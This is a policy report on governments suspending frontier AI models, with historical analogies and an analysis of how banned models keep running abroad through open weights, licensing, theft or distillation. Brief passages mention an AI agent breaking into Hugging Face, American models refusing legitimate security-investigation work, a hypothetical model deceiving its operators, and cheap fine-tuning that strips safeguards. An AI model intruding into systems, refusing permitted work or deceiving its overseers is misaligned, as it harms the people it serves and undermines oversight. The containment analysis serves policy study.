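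Even a valid export order could not have stopped Americans from using the models at home. Christakis looked for another law that would have done so quickly and found none. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes at least largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to compelling production than to preventing it, and no agency can recall AI software as the drug regulator can recall a medicine. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users. A developer with reliable nationality checks could have obeyed the same letter and kept serving its American customers.

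Anthropic negotiated, and the controls ended without a court ruling. The company was preparing to go public and had good reason to avoid another fight with the government. A developer with less to lose might have sued, so the June shutdown was fast partly because of Anthropic's position.

### Allies and the "kill switch"

Politicians in allied countries saw that a model they used or hoped to use could disappear overnight because of a decision in Washington. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left used the case to argue against dependence on America, and Bardella called for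 support for the French developer Mistral. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, wanted Europe to have its own language models and open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to ignore the lesson and fail to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he told reporters (Fortune, 2026).

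Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took the restrictions as evidence that the country needs more "sovereign AI capability" (City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). Four days after the order, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in such capability, including £1.1 billion for hardware (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that a group of companies including the arms maker BAE Systems announced plans for a fully sovereign British frontier model.

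Not all of this was a response to the order, since the European Union had launched its technological sovereignty package earlier in June. Technological sovereignty will be hard to achieve. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country, including China, comes close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to worry the administration.

Christakis disagrees with the many critics who called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, though he had also criticised it for sorting people by nationality when the supposed danger was misuse. He points out that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans, and seemed content when that happened. He thinks the order singled out foreigners because export law distinguishes them from Americans, and the government had no other tool that worked as fast.

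This is persuasive about 12 June but less so about what followed, when nationality did affect who had access. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been about to join Project Glasswing and learned that it would no longer get access. The government may not have intended to punish its allies, but it left them waiting on its decisions, which is what they had complained about. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government had also made Anthropic do to its allies what NSPM-11, signed a week earlier, forbids any supplier to do to the United States.

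Five US senators warned in August that unpredictable orders would push companies and governments, at home and abroad, towards Chinese models (U.S. Senate (2026), *Senate AI Model Access Letter*). Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, thinks allies will not adopt American models if Washington keeps restricting them without warning (Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*). If they are right, each abrupt shutdown reduces the number of users the next one can affect.

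### GLM-5.2 as a substitute

The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, to its subscribers. On 16 June it published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them for almost any purpose (Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, but it took advantage of the timing. It declared that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment", and its shares rose more than 30 per cent on the next trading day (Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*).

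GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes, far too much for a laptop. But people can use it without running it themselves, and it can be hosted outside China. Willison found nine companies offering it through a single marketplace, most charging $4.40 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), compared with the $50 that Fable 5 cost.

GLM-5.2 was also a weaker model. On a test of how well AI agents produce business documents, it scored 1,266 points, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and Fable 5 scored 1,587, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026). These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, and on the usual scale they imply that Fable 5 would win about 86 per cent of direct comparisons with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.8 about 63 per cent. Customers who lost Fable 5 and cared most about quality could therefore go back to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's older model.

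GLM-5.2 was attractive because no government could withdraw it. Stamos said that companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of open-weight models. Fortune's AI editor found many more American firms discussing open models, but said that the best ones are Chinese, so using them may hurt a firm's reputation, and Washington might also ban their use (Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*). The order strengthened an existing trend. In the week of the order, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, the marketplace Willison used, were all Chinese.

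Refusals by American models, like suspensions, can send users to Chinese models. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing the work, according to the senators' letter.

The Wall Street Journal reported a security firm's view that GLM-5.2 was as good as Mythos 5 for hacking. Jeremy Kahn was not convinced. GLM-5.2 could find many of the same flaws, as could several other models, but he saw no indication that it could combine them into working attacks without human help, the ability that set Mythos 5 apart. He expected an open model to do this within months. The June order therefore probably kept a dangerous ability from some people, but could not have done so for long.

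### Nobody is known to have run the suspended models

Fable 5 stays switched off when a customer replaces it with GLM-5.2. There is no public report of anyone running either suspended model after the order. Cisco and Dragos were using an older version with Anthropic's permission. Ferren mentions reports that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models before the order, but he does not suggest they had taken the weights. If they were using Anthropic's service, the shutdown stopped them too.

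Easy substitution may even make shelter less likely, because few customers will go to the trouble of obtaining forbidden weights when a legal model does nearly the same job. The exceptions would be customers who need something only the suspended model can do, which in June was the most advanced hacking.

Austria came closest to offering shelter. In a letter released on 28 June, its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Proell, asked the European Commission to explore bringing Anthropic into the European Union, with the promise of capital and legal certainty (Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*). He did not say how this could happen, and he was inviting the company to move, not proposing that Europe run its models against the company's wishes. While the controls lasted, sending the weights to a European data centre would have been an export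 that needed Lutnick's licence. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, before anyone had to decide whether to try sending them.

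## When states have destroyed dangerous assets and when they have kept them

Both models suspended in June 2026 came back within three weeks. No state is publicly known to have deleted a leading AI model, so the nearest evidence comes from older decisions about other dangerous assets. The United States and Russia have kept the last stocks of the smallpox virus. Eight states declared chemical weapons and destroyed them. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs. Most countries gave up anti-personnel landmines, but five have since left the treaty that bans them.

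These cases are evidence about when a state will permanently destroy something it might want later. They have no bearing on how an AI agent would respond to a threat, because nobody can deter a virus or a mine.

### Smallpox: condemned and kept

Smallpox died out in the 1970s, but two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the last official stocks of the virus. The World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), has argued about destroying these stocks since 1986. Dawn reported that at a heated session in 2011, the United States and Russia wanted to keep the virus for science, while other countries wanted it destroyed.

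The World Health Assembly agreed long ago that the remaining stocks of smallpox virus should be destroyed, but it has repeatedly postponed the date. In 2007 it asked for a major review of smallpox research, in time for its 2011 meeting. In 2011 it reaffirmed its earlier decisions, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), a report written because destruction was on the agenda again. By 2024 members of WHO's executive board were asking for regular inspections of the two laboratories that hold the virus, which suggests that they did not expect it to be destroyed soon. The People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners, quotes the board's discussion in its briefing *Smallpox eradication*.

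Supporters of keeping the virus argue that researchers may need it to test vaccines and drugs in case smallpox returns. The board noted that many countries had used smallpox countermeasures against mpox, a related disease. This shows that the countermeasures are useful, but it doesn't settle the two sides' disagreement over whether improving them still requires live virus.

Delay also has the advantage, largely unrelated to science, of keeping the choice open, since a state can destroy the virus later but cannot undo its destruction. Guarding two laboratories costs a great power little, so there is always an argument for waiting. The countries that want the virus destroyed can vote in the Assembly but cannot force either holder to comply.

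Inspectors can visit the two laboratories known to hold smallpox, but they cannot establish that nobody else has kept a sample. A laboratory can grow more virus from a single sample, which makes smallpox more like a set of model weights than bombs or mines are.

### Chemical weapons: destroyed over 26 years

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members have destroyed 72,304 metric tonnes, according to OPCW figures. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* reports that Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, so the two old rivals held more than nine-tenths of the total.

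The United States had ten years to finish the work and needed extensions. On 7 July 2023, workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky processed the last rocket, which was filled with the nerve agent sarin, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors verified the destruction of 358 tonnes that year, according to the OPCW's annual report (2024).

Washington and Moscow probably found chemical weapons easier to give up because both had nuclear arsenals and large conventional forces, and because gas is much less useful against troops with masks and suits. Each could also follow the other's progress, since destroying tens of thousands of tonnes of munitions takes years and a purpose-built plant, and inspectors were there to watch.

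These totals cover only what governments declared. International investigators found that Syria's air force dropped sarin in 2017, after the country's declared stock had been destroyed. Inspectors can confirm that a state destroyed the weapons it declared, but they have a much harder time confirming that it declared all of them.

### South Africa: destroyed first, checked afterwards

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. According to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, each of the six contained an estimated 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, for a total of roughly 300 to 360 kilograms. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction on 26 February 1990. Kelley (2020), who took part in the later inspections, calls South Africa the only country to have produced military nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up.

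South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs without outside monitoring, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and admitted only in March 1993 that the bombs had existed. President de Klerk said the threat had receded because the Cold War was over and Cuban troops were leaving Angola. Some observers suspected that his government also did not want to leave a bomb to the Black majority government that would succeed it. A state that fears who will inherit a weapon has a reason to destroy it rather than store it.

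The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then had to verify a dismantlement that had already happened. Inspectors estimated how much highly enriched uranium South Africa's pilot plant could have produced over its life and compared this with the amount the government had declared, because a hidden bomb should have left some of the uranium missing. By September 1993 they had concluded that the figures were consistent, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

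South Africa also said it had destroyed the drawings and computer software for the bombs, according to *South Africa* (2023), an archived note from the time of the inspections. Inspectors could not check this as they checked the uranium, because copying a drawing uses up no material they could count. Destroying records had also made the uranium harder to account for. Officials had to give the IAEA thousands of pages of other documents to reconstruct the production history (South African History Online), and the agency did not confirm the dismantlement until August 1994.

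South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons but kept highly enriched uranium, which it would need to build new ones. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa* puts the country's present stock at between 100 and 1,000 kilograms, held under IAEA safeguards.

### Landmines: given up, then wanted back

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, formally the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, bans mines that a person sets off by stepping on or touching them. Campaigners wanted the ban because mines keep killing long after the fighting has moved on. Mines and other unexploded weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 84 per cent of them civilians, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* by MAG, a mine-clearance charity.

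Much of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention has worked. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counts 94 states that have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. Two members are very late, according to the Convention's *Preliminary Observations on Stockpile Destruction and the Retention of Anti-Personnel Mines* (2025). Greece should have finished in 2008 but still had 261,347 mines at the end of 2024. Ukraine's deadline was 2010, years before Russia first invaded, and it last reported 3,364,433 mines remaining.

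Members may also keep some mines to train people in finding, clearing and destroying them. In June 2025, 60 states were keeping 115,078 mines for this purpose. Finland had the most, at 15,509.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust because the treaty has no standing inspectorate like the OPCW and relies mainly on members' annual reports. Only 79 of the 163 reports due in 2025 had arrived by the end-of-year meeting, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025). Togo's last report on the mines it keeps dates from 2004. Even an honest government may not know how many mines it has. In 2020 the Gambia reported that it had found 3,000 mines it had not known about.

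In 2025 five of Russia's neighbours gave notice that they were leaving the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did so on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to the convention's *Final report* (2025). Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Other countries have joined, and the treaty now has 162 members.

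*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the departing governments blamed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Four of them asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border in the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence). *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns* (Radio Canada International) reports that Finland's armed forces had concluded that mines would slow an attacker and reduce casualties among their own troops, and that conscripts could easily learn to use them.

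After joining the Ottawa Convention in 2012, Finland bought modern anti-tank mines, directed fragmentation charges, drones, night-vision equipment and rocket launchers to replace its anti-personnel mines, according to Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing*. The armed forces still value these substitutes, but they want anti-personnel mines as well. Under the treaty, Finland could not even plan for their return until it had left, according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*. It expects the first new ones in 2027.

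Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) notes that withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty normally takes effect after six months, but not if the state enters an armed conflict in the meantime. A country that wants to be free to use mines in a war therefore has to withdraw before the war starts. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they had no control over Ukraine's mines.

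### Which conditions mattered

| Asset | Military usefulness to the holders | Substitutes | Whether a rival keeps its own | Ease of inspection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | Mainly research on defences | Disputed | Yes; both holders do | Easy at two laboratories, very hard elsewhere | Kept |
| Chemical weapons | Modest by the 1990s | Many | The two largest holders destroyed theirs in parallel | Good for declared stocks | Declared stocks destroyed |
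| South African bombs | Low once the threat receded | Conventional forces | No nuclear rival in the region | Good for uranium, poor for designs | Destroyed |
| Anti-personnel mines | High for states that fear invasion | Partial | Yes, in Russia's case | Poor | Mostly destroyed; five states withdrew |

Ease of inspection only partly explains whether states destroy dangerous assets. South Africa destroyed its bombs before any inspector arrived, and dozens of countries destroyed their mines with hardly anyone checking. The smallpox laboratories are open to inspection and still have the virus. Inspection helps convince other states that a weapon has been destroyed, but a state that no longer wants a weapon will often destroy it without inspection.

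Fear of a rival mattered more, though it did not decide the question alone. The 2025 progress report of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention lists 31 states outside the treaty, including both sides of several old rivalries: Armenia and Azerbaijan, India and Pakistan, and the two Koreas. This is perhaps because neither side wanted to disarm first. But Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, trace how the Baltic states, Finland and Poland joined one by one while Russia stayed out and kept its mines. Those governments changed their minds when they came to see a Russian attack as likely enough that they might need mines themselves.

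The best predictor of what a state will do therefore seems to be whether it expects to need the asset and whether it has an adequate substitute. This is close to the inequality drawn from the Pentagon's dependence on Claude. The gap between an asset and its substitute can also widen again, as it did in Finland, where a substitute that was good enough in peacetime looked less adequate once war was a real prospect.

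Smallpox doesn't fit this account very well, since neither holder would need the virus to fight a war. It has survived because it is so easy to keep. Chemical munitions are bulky, and old ones leak. South Africa had to give up its nuclear arsenal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The smallpox virus is stored in freezers and does no harm unless somebody steals it or makes a mistake, so its holders can always put off deciding whether to destroy it.

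Four cases are too few to prove any of this, and they are not a fair sample. South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs when it no longer faced the threat they were built for, but the United States and Russia, which still fear each other, have reduced their arsenals while keeping thousands of warheads. If leading AI models turn out to matter as much to the balance of power as those warheads do, South Africa is a poor guide to what the models' owners would accept.

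### Why a model would be harder to destroy

A government that has shut down a model could keep it at least as easily as states have kept the smallpox virus. Stopping the service and locking away the weights removes most of the danger immediately. Deleting the weights as well makes sense only if the remaining risk, mainly that a thief or a later government will run them, outweighs the value of being able to bring the model back. Researchers would also have a good argument for keeping a model that had deceived its operators, because they would want to find out why. States have kept the smallpox virus in freezers for decades for much the same reason.

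Exceptions for research would weaken a ban on an AI model more than they weakened the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty allowed Finland to keep 15,509 mines for training, far too few to defend a long border, so Finland now has to manufacture more. A laboratory that keeps a single copy of a model's weights for study keeps the whole capability, and could put the model back into service within hours.

Nor is there much for an inspector to count. Even the weights of GLM-5.2, the large Chinese model released in June, fit on one ordinary hard drive. The IAEA could compare South Africa's declared uranium with what its plant could have produced, because uranium in a hidden bomb is missing from somewhere else. Copying a file leaves the original intact. Records of the computing used in training might show that a developer had made a large model, but they would say nothing about how many copies it made afterwards.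 A promise to delete weights is thus closer to South Africa's promise about its drawings and software, which the world more or less had to believe. (Technical checks on running models may help, and belong with the agreements that would use them.)

Honest developers would also have trouble deleting every copy. The Gambia overlooked 3,000 mines, and a company with backups in several data centres could likewise miss a copy by mistake. Ukraine cannot reach 605 mines it left in Russian-occupied Crimea, and a developer may similarly be unable to reach weights installed on a customer's closed network. South Africa's trouble with its records suggests that a developer told to delete a model should keep its logs of where it sent the weights, even though it may be tempted to destroy them along with the model.

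Rivalry would make this worse, because two governments that cannot tell whether the other has deleted a model each have a reason to keep a copy in case the other has kept one. The mine treaty shows that states sometimes disarm without proof that others have done so, and with a rival outside the agreement, as long as they don't expect to need the weapon soon. Governments that already use AI in their wars are unlikely to make that assumption about AI models.

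### Why a model may be easier to give up

A mine from the 1990s can still stop an infantryman, and the smallpox virus is as infectious as it was in 1986, but a leading AI model falls behind within a year or so as better ones come out. The World Health Assembly has been debating whether to destroy the remaining smallpox stocks since before the Soviet Union collapsed. After a similar delay, any AI model now in service would be obsolete.

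A government that is unwilling to lose its best model today may not mind losing it in eighteen months, when a newer one does the same work better. Pentagon officials were praising Claude's replacements within seven months of the ban. A state with several capable suppliers would be in a similar position to the United States with its chemical weapons, which it could give up because it had plenty of other weapons.

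This helps less in an emergency, when a government has to act while the model is still valuable. It also doesn't reduce the difficulty of switching, which was most of the Pentagon's problem. By the time a model is obsolete, keeping it is also less risky, because anyone who stole it could get something better elsewhere. A government then loses little by either deleting the model or leaving it in storage.

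This evidence suggests that if a valuable model misbehaved, a government would most likely stop using it, guard it, and keep postponing its destruction, as the United States and Russia have done with smallpox. Deletion is more plausible if a better model is already in service and the government fears theft, or whoever comes to power next, more than it fears regretting the loss. South Africa's government may have had a similar fear about who would inherit its bombs.

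Even if a state destroyed its own copies of a model, the shutdown would still depend on everyone else. In late 2024 the United States, which never joined the mine treaty, announced two shipments of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which had promised not to have any. Delivering mines takes a military supply chain, but a foreign holder of a model's weights could restore them by sending a file.

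## How a model banned in one country can run in another

A banned model can keep running abroad even if no one sends its weights there after the ban. The developer may already be based there, thousands of people may already hold copies, or a rival may have trained an imitation. The new operator needs different things in each case, and different measures could stop it.

The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models and also runs them as a service. Governments on four continents restricted it between January 2025 and October 2026. Their main complaint was that the service sends users' data to China. None of them acted because of something a model had done, and none tried to have the weights deleted. The case is good evidence of how a restricted model stays available, but weaker evidence of how hard a government would try to stop a model it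 thought dangerous in itself.

### A foreign developer that goes on serving other countries

When a government bans a foreign company's model, the weights and the chips stay where they are. Only users' requests and the model's answers cross the border. The government can try to block that traffic, pressure the companies that carry it, or count on the developer wanting to keep its customers.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante (2025), restricted DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data on 30 January 2025. The companies behind the chatbot had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, a defence that the American face-recognition company Clearview AI has also tried. When the Garante acted, the app was already missing from Italian app stores, but Italians were still using the website, according to the data protection blog datenschutz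 notizen.

The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek in May to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for doing so. When the company did none of these, the office reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content. European law required the two companies to review the report but let them decide whether to remove the apps. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that the app was still available in August, that Google had refused to remove it and that Apple had not answered.

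South Korea was more successful for a while. DeepSeek admitted it had neglected some of the country's privacy rules, and new downloads of the app stopped in mid-February 2025. The service returned at the end of April, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). DeepSeek presumably cooperated because it wanted Korean users, and a company with that motive may obey a ban it could easily evade.

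Users can also get round a national block with virtual private networks, which hide their location and, as GZERO Media points out, make software difficult to ban. Many people won't bother, so a block can still reduce use a great deal. But even a perfect block would leave the model running in the rest of the world. Only the developer's home state can stop the whole service, as the United States did with Fable 5, and China did not want to do that to DeepSeek. After the American restrictions became public, China's foreign ministry promised to defend the rights of Chinese companies (Chan (2026), in *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*).

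### What the DeepSeek restrictions covered

Most governments restricted only their own staff. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Direction Update* (2025), for example, required federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from all government systems and devices and prevent their use. Taiwan and Texas had made similar rules a few days earlier (OECD, *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns*, 2025). The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB (2025), published a warning in July, and the Czech government banned DeepSeek's services from state-owned devices that week.

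US federal agencies at first decided individually whether to restrict DeepSeek. In early 2025, parts of the Commerce Department told staff not to download, view or access anything related to it, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. An order covering all federal civilian agencies followed in the summer of 2026 and became public in October. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates the letter from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin to 26 June, while Chan dates the order to late July.

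| Government | Date | What the restriction covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | The app, and the handling of Italian users' data | Garante; Insurance Journal |
| Taiwan | Around 1 February 2025 | Use by government departments | OECD |
| Texas, New York, Virginia, North Carolina | Early 2025 | State-owned devices | GZERO Media |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Federal government systems and devices | Australian Department of Home Affairs |
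| South Korea | February to April 2025 | New downloads of the app; also, for a time, access by industry ministry staff | Insurance Journal |
| Germany | June 2025 | A request to Apple and Google to remove the app | Berlin Data Protection Commissioner |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | DeepSeek's services on state-owned devices | NÚKIB |
| Netherlands | By late July 2025 | Use of the app by civil servants | Insurance Journal |
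| United States | Summer 2026, public in October | DeepSeek's products, and products developed with them, in civilian agencies | Johnson; Chan |

The American order affects other companies' products the most. Agencies must remove third-party software developed using DeepSeek, so they have to find out which model is inside the products they buy. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* notes that this affects firms selling such software to the government, although there is no nationwide ban. The Pentagon's contractors had much the same problem when they had to look for Claude in their products. Johnson reports that an agency can ask for an exception, for instance if it could not otherwise carry out an essential task.

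*DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the order does not cover private computers or personal use, and that third-party versions will be hard to track. An American company that does no business with the government could keep using DeepSeek's models.

### Copies that people have already downloaded

The Czech ban exempts DeepSeek's open models if their code can be inspected and they run locally without being able to contact the company's servers. Czech organisations that want to use DeepSeek therefore have to host the model themselves, as Tom's Hardware's *Czechia warns that DeepSeek can share all user information* explains. In Australia, the Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* makes nearly the same exception but also requires suitable safeguards.

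The Czech Republic and Victoria both banned the company's service but expressly allowed officials to run its models. This exception makes sense if the worry is where the data goes, since a model on a closed local network sends nothing to China. A government worried that the model deceived its users would have no reason to allow the exception and would have to pursue the copies, which neither government has tried to do.

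Western companies also host the models. Microsoft and Amazon both added DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud services at the end of January 2025, the same week that Italy acted against the app. An American customer could therefore use the Chinese model without sending anything to a Chinese server. In October 2026 DeepSeek's models were still widely available in the United States and mostly free to use, according to Chan.

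With open weights, nothing needs to cross a border after the ban, because the files are already on both sides. The new operator needs only chips and free software, and can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how ordinary programs let people run compressed versions of open models on consumer hardware.

A determined government could still order domestic cloud companies and download sites to remove the model, and most of them would probably comply. That would end convenient access for many people, but it would not reach private copies or foreign hosts. Modified copies would be harder to identify, because they can circulate under names that give no hint of where they came from. By 2025 Hugging Face held more than two million public models, and its users increasingly made modified versions instead of only running the originals.

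Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, concludes that no single country is likely to contain open weights. He also argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards places where nobody is watching. He cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure includes organisations that only suspected such use, and because office rules carry lighter penalties than a national ban. His conclusion about containment does not depend on the survey, since it follows from how easily files can be copied.

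China could limit what DeepSeek publishes next. Chan reported that China proposed restrictions in October 2026 on exporting certain advanced AI models. Such a rule might keep future weights in China, but it could not bring back weights that are already abroad.

### How much hardware a copy needs

R1 has 671 billion weights. If each takes one byte of memory, the model takes up 671 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, can hold

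8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes.

The model fits on that one machine and leaves 457 gigabytes free, which helps because the chips also have to store data for every conversation in progress. GLM-5.2 uses two bytes per weight and would need two such servers, but it would fit on one if compressed to one byte per weight.

A single server might be enough for a laboratory or a small company, but not for a popular service. Suppose, for illustration, that a server can produce 4,000 tokens a second in total and that each person needs 20 a second for a comfortable reply speed. It can then serve 200 people at once, so serving a million at once would take 5,000 servers, or 40,000 chips, before counting spares. The operator would also need a great deal of electricity and staff to maintain the machines.

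Training the model further is harder than running it. A common method uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the computers must store recent corrections to the weights as well as the weights themselves. R1 would need about 10,700 gigabytes, so holding the model in memory during training would take ten of these servers. Finishing in a reasonable time would take many more, and a developer that wants to keep up with its rivals also needs new data and enough computing power for experiments that fail.

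Small changes cost much less. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, weakened a model's safeguards. A new host could therefore change how a model behaves long before it could make the model much more capable.

Dozens of countries have enough hardware to run a single copy of a banned model, but very few could realistically offer it to the whole world. Gomes cites a count of 39 countries with public cloud data centres, including 30 where those centres offered the kind of chips that AI models need. Large-scale computing is much more concentrated. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else.

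Limits on chip sales make hosting harder but do not rule it out. By December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for over 600 eight-chip servers. Tracking chips after sale might have caught these shipments earlier, but a host that needs only one server is harder to catch.

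### A licence or a move abroad

The public has no copies of a closed model, so a foreign operator needs someone to supply the weights. The developer could do this by licensing the model to a foreign firm, opening a subsidiary or moving its headquarters. The weights must then cross the border, unless the developer already keeps a copy in a data centre abroad. The operator also needs chips to run the model and engineers who understand it, and a willing developer can supply the engineers along with the weights.

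If the developer helps to run the model abroad, the main obstacles are legal. Export controls like June's can bar it from sending the weights out of the country, and its home government also has power over its staff, bank accounts and remaining business. A small developer with foreign investors and little left to lose at home might defy its government anyway, though no developer is publicly known to have moved abroad to keep a banned model running.

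The order may also come too late. If a foreign firm already holds the weights under licence, the government that issued the order has to persuade the firm, or the firm's own government, to stop using the model. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* mentions an earlier American proposal to make companies secure any models they store or train overseas. Such security guards against theft, but it is less help against a licensee that holds the weights lawfully and refuses to give them up.

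Governments can draft an order so that a company cannot escape it by renaming or reorganising itself. The Czech restrictions, for example, apply to DeepSeek and any predecessor, successor, parent, subsidiary or affiliate. An independent licensee might still fall outside that wording, though the American ban on products developed using DeepSeek would probably cover it. But both rules govern what officials in the ordering state may use, so a licensee with customers elsewhere could ignore them.

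### Theft

A thief can copy the model's files from the developer, a cloud supplier or a customer's network and send them abroad without the developer's cooperation. Transferring 671 gigabytes at one gigabit a second takes about an hour and a half. A developer that monitors its outgoing traffic might notice, but an insider might carry the files out on a hard drive instead.

The thief then needs suitable chips and enough skill to run an unfamiliar model without its usual software. An intelligence service could probably manage both. A criminal group would find it harder, and could not advertise the model publicly without revealing what it had. Stolen weights would therefore be more useful to a state that wants to use the model itself than to a company that wants to sell it.

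The Cipher Brief's article argues that unreleased models are the most tempting target, because they are the most advanced and may help to build still better ones. If someone stole one, outsiders might never learn that it existed, let alone that it was still running after its developer had shut it down. The article reports that some experts think today's commercial security products cannot protect internet-connected systems from a hostile state. As evidence of the risk, it cites hackers who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and saw details of its designs, and a former Google employee charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. These cases show that determined people can take secrets from leading companies, but neither involved the theft of a finished leading model.

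OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, a summary in a database of AI incidents, reports that outsiders gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor. It mentions no loss of weights, and a stolen login alone does not let anyone run a model after its developer switches it off.

Suspending the service does little to prevent theft, since the developer still has the model's files. Moving them to machines with no internet connection would make theft much harder, and the developer could do that soon after the service stopped. Deleting the files would prevent future theft but would not affect a copy that someone had already taken.

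### Training an imitation

A developer can copy much of what a competitor's model does without getting its weights. In distillation, the developer asks the model many questions, records the answers and trains another model to respond similarly, so only text has to cross the border. The developer needs a model of its own to train, enough chips to train it, and access to the original model while collecting answers.

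DeepSeek openly transferred reasoning skills from its own R1 model to smaller ones, as The Cipher Brief's article explains. American companies have long accused Chinese rivals of doing the same with American models without permission (Gonzalez, 2026, *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*). According to Johnson, American developers and the federal government had accused DeepSeek of "systematically" distilling American models. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba have faced similar accusations.

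The accusers compete with these companies or want to restrain them, and an accusation of copying doesn't establish how much of a model's ability came from copying. DeepSeek also had capable researchers and its own methods. But the technique clearly works to some extent, since DeepSeek published smaller models it had made this way.

Developers can cap requests, close suspicious accounts and refuse customers in certain countries. These limits are hard to enforce because an imitator can spread its questions over many accounts that look like those of ordinary customers. Shutting down the original model is more effective because the imitator can't collect any more answers from it, though it can keep training on those it already has.

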